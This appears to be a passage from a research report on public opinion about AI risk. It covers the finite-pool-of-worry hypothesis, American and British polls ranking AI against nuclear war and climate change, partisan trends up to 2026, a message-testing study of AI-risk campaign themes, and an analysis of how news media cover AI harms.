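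*Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern in several countries. Weber, who had proposed the hypothesis, was a co-author. The paper found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry but some for a finite pool of attention. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that as attention to COVID-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry about them less.

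Not every study agrees. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a review of the research, notes that climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. It also describes an experiment in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate.

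Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own study took place in Ukraine, where the competing danger was a war. In a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in autumn 2023, they asked how much the war had changed people's lives and how worried people were about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. This is the opposite of what a finite pool of worry would produce. But they surveyed people only once, so the war may not have caused the difference, and some people may give strong answers to every question.

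### Would AI be any different?

All of these studies measured what happened to concern about climate change when another crisis came along, but none of them looked at AI as that crisis. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, so they could have checked whether headlines about AI extinction made those issues seem less important, but their main text doesn't report a result for that question.

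Three months of lockdown barely changed how seriously British people took climate change. Reading a few articles about superintelligence is a much milder experience and is unlikely to have a larger effect. Concern about climate change may be unusually hard to displace, though, because people have had decades to form a view of it. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Concern about a newer problem, such as preparing for an engineered pandemic, might be easier to displace.

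Attention could still matter even if worry stays the same. During the pandemic, British people tweeted about climate change less than half as often as before, though they took it as seriously as ever. A politician who judged public opinion by what people were discussing would have wrongly concluded that voters no longer cared about the climate. A long run of stories about AI could mislead politicians in the same way.

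## Where does the public rank AI among the threats it worries about?

About three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer choose AI from a list that also includes nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and almost nobody calls it the most important political issue. These results are consistent, because someone can worry about AI while worrying more about nuclear war and most of all about paying the rent.

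### Three ways to ask

The simplest way to measure public worry is to ask people how concerned they are about one danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports a national poll of American adults on how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The wording "could potentially threaten" sets a low bar, since people who think extinction very unlikely may still be concerned about it.

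A second method is to have people compare dangers. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 adult American citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34%, a pandemic by 26%, an asteroid or meteor by 22%, and robots or AI by only 16%. Because of the three-choice limit, the 16% excludes anyone who thought AI was the fourth most likely cause.

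The third method is to ask people what matters most to them without mentioning AI. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on 28 surveys, found that under 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Unprompted, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

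Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than others to prioritize AI, at roughly 7% compared with between 5% and 6%.

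It is too harsh to say that voters don't care about extinction from AI. A voter asked to pick two issues may choose prices and health care because those problems are more immediate. Some may think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician could prevent it. Others may have called it "likely" without much thought.

### AI beside nuclear war and climate change

In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult American citizens about nine possible causes of extinction, one at a time. People could be concerned about as many as they liked, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. The table compares some of those answers with answers from the August 2025 poll, in which people had only three choices.

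| Cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Among the three most likely, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI's figure is about two-thirds lower in the second column, and it falls behind asteroids, while the figure for nuclear war is only a sixth lower. The polls were more than two years apart, and one asked about concern while the other asked about likelihood, so the number of choices may not explain the whole difference. But a quarter of Americans will say they are concerned about an alien invasion, so some of the concern about AI is probably just a readiness to say yes when asked about something frightening.

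Naming a cause also seems to increase concern. Early in the 2023 poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the broader event that includes it.

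The order of the questions mattered less than critics had expected. Earlier that month, YouGov had polled 20,810 adults and asked about AI ending humanity just after mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity", which critics said would frighten people into agreeing. For the smaller poll, YouGov removed that mention and let people say that the outcome was impossible. It again found 46% concerned.

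In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five specific threats listed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of respondents in the same organisation's polling agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. These results are compatible because people could agree with the statement without ranking AI first.

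People rate the extinction risks from AI and climate change much more similarly when pollsters ask about each separately. In another American survey, YouGov found that a quarter of people thought climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, close to the 27% of voters who said this about AI. The samples differed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that many people find both outcomes believable and pick climate change when they have to choose.

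Answers also differ by party. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans selected climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans selected AI. Respondents could choose only three threats, so a Democrat who chose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic could not also choose AI. The gap therefore doesn't establish that Republicans were more afraid of AI.

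### The polls of 2026

Americans had clearer views on the speed of AI development than on where it might lead. In July 2026, 63% told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, 24% that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. Between the two polls, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned in public, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Comparing different pollsters' results gives a rough measure of change, but Quinnipiac's own figures also held steady. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

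More people want AI companies to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac University offered people four options, 47% wanted development to slow and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting another September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

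In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% who worry about survival may therefore be imagining a terrorist or hostile government using AI, whereas campaigners such as Nate Soares mostly warn about AI that nobody controls.

In November 2026 Our World in Data compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI and found more negative than positive answers in every one. The size of the negative share depends a good deal on whether there is a middle option. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of Americans call AI's present impact on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% expect a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive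 one. Quinnipiac, which reported no middle option, had the highest negative share of the three.

The 32-country survey that Ipsos published in 2026 found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The five countries where Trippenbach and colleagues found AI low on the list of problems are all in Europe and North America, so nervousness alone evidently doesn't make AI a priority. People in India or Brazil may rank the dangers differently.

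### Has the fear grown?

In Britain, YouGov has repeated the question that lets people choose up to three likely causes of extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% by the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the first open letter of that year. No other cause gained support over those fifteen months, but nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead. The American figure for 2025, 16%, is close to the British one, but the countries differ, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion stayed the same between 2023 and 2025.

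General unease about AI has followed a similar path. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it does was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, through the most recent survey in June 2026, despite many developments in AI over those three years.

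A steady average can hide different trends among groups, though. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the September 2026 figures at 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division on 18–21 September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A few days earlier, Trump had posted that the danger was a hoax, and some Republicans may have followed him. But conservatives were about as worried as in 2023, so his posts can't explain the rise among liberals.

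If this continues, fear of AI could divide Americans by party as climate change does. That would matter to campaigners, whose supporters have ranged from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry. Majorities of both parties still think AI is moving too fast.

Public worry about AI has grown most clearly over jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, a larger change in eleven months than Pew has recorded in three years. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs over the next decade, Semafor reported.

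### Which warnings move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether campaigners would do better to talk about jobs than about extinction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 short messages about AI risks, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they could give every message nine out of ten. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, or three or four times per person.

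Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

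Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can distort a theme's result. Mental health's average fell sharply because of a message about a chatbot therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The existential-risk messages may have been poor examples too. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether a message persuades people or gets them to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme might therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

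Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction perform badly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason fits their own results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better. People also regularly rank nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, so they are evidently willing to think about dying in one. The third reason is more convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that everyone has seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas an AI takeover resembles only films.

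The study was designed to find out how to mobilise people. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk; the agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. On the Centre's website, Trippenbach and colleagues say they want everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for new rules. This aim is legitimate and they are open about it, but a message that gets people to act may not leave them better informed. They note that a vivid story, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can make people think such deaths are more common than they are. They still recommend such stories, however rare the harm, because the stories raise public interest in AI.

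A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs could also win the wrong policies. Voters worried about unemployment might be satisfied with retraining schemes and a tax on automation, neither of which would stop anyone from building a machine they couldn't control. An ethics society that wants its audience to understand a danger has no reason to drop the subject because it came last in a test of slogans.

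### What the newspapers put first

If the press mostly covers other dangers from AI, that may be why readers rank extinction low. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles related to AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o, which identified 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. Its sorting closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each of four categories. One article could mention several.

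| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

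The first category, which includes inequality and economic disruption, ranked highest in South Africa and the United States. The press in the other four countries most often covered malicious use, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. Warnings of extinction fall mainly into another category, unsafe or failing systems, which also covers unreliable chatbots. Even with those included, its highest shares were only 21.4% of articles in Israel and 20.0% in the United States. That is still far more attention than before 2016, when the *New York Times* rarely mentioned loss of control, according to Fast and Horvitz.

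Allaham and colleagues compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use (43.1% of articles) and discrimination (36.1%) most, and social and economic harm much less (25.7%). Left-wing outlets covered social and economic harm (36.7%) and malicious use (36.2%) about equally, and discrimination less (24.9%).

The same category could cover different, even opposite, concerns in right-wing and left-wing outlets. On discrimination, right-wing outlets reported on a Google image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and on chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. On unsafe systems, left-wing outlets focused on chatbots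 with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets focused on machines that might wipe out humanity.

Some of this coverage matches the polls. American papers wrote most about economic and social harm, and Americans worry a great deal about jobs. Malicious use received more coverage than unsafe systems, and more people fear humans using AI than fear autonomous agents. The coverage of extinction in right-wing outlets also fits the polls from 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, but not those from 2026, when liberals were far more worried. The articles studied end in October 2024, and left-wing outlets may have changed their coverage since.

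Concern about privacy is harder to explain by news coverage. Privacy was the second least covered category across the six countries, yet *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of American voters thought AI hurt privacy, more than the 56% who thought it hurt job creation. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 83% of Americans were concerned about its effect on privacy, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. People can know that their phones collect data about them without reading the news. Such direct experience may be one reason why present harms worry people more than extinction does, a pattern Hoes and Gilardi also found.

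The sample also has gaps. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. More importantly, they counted only how many AI stories covered each harm. Explaining why AI ranks below nuclear war would require comparing the amount of news about AI with the amount about war, climate change and disease.

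The best evidence that news affects the ranking is the shift in British opinion after Russia invaded Ukraine. In January 2022, the month before the invasion, 43% of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was among the most likely causes of human extinction, about the same share as for climate change. After the invasion, the figure rose to 61% without any campaign to raise it, while the figures for other causes hardly moved. The August 2025 ranking, in which 16% of Americans chose AI, predates the attack on Hugging Face by almost a year, so AI may have moved up since.
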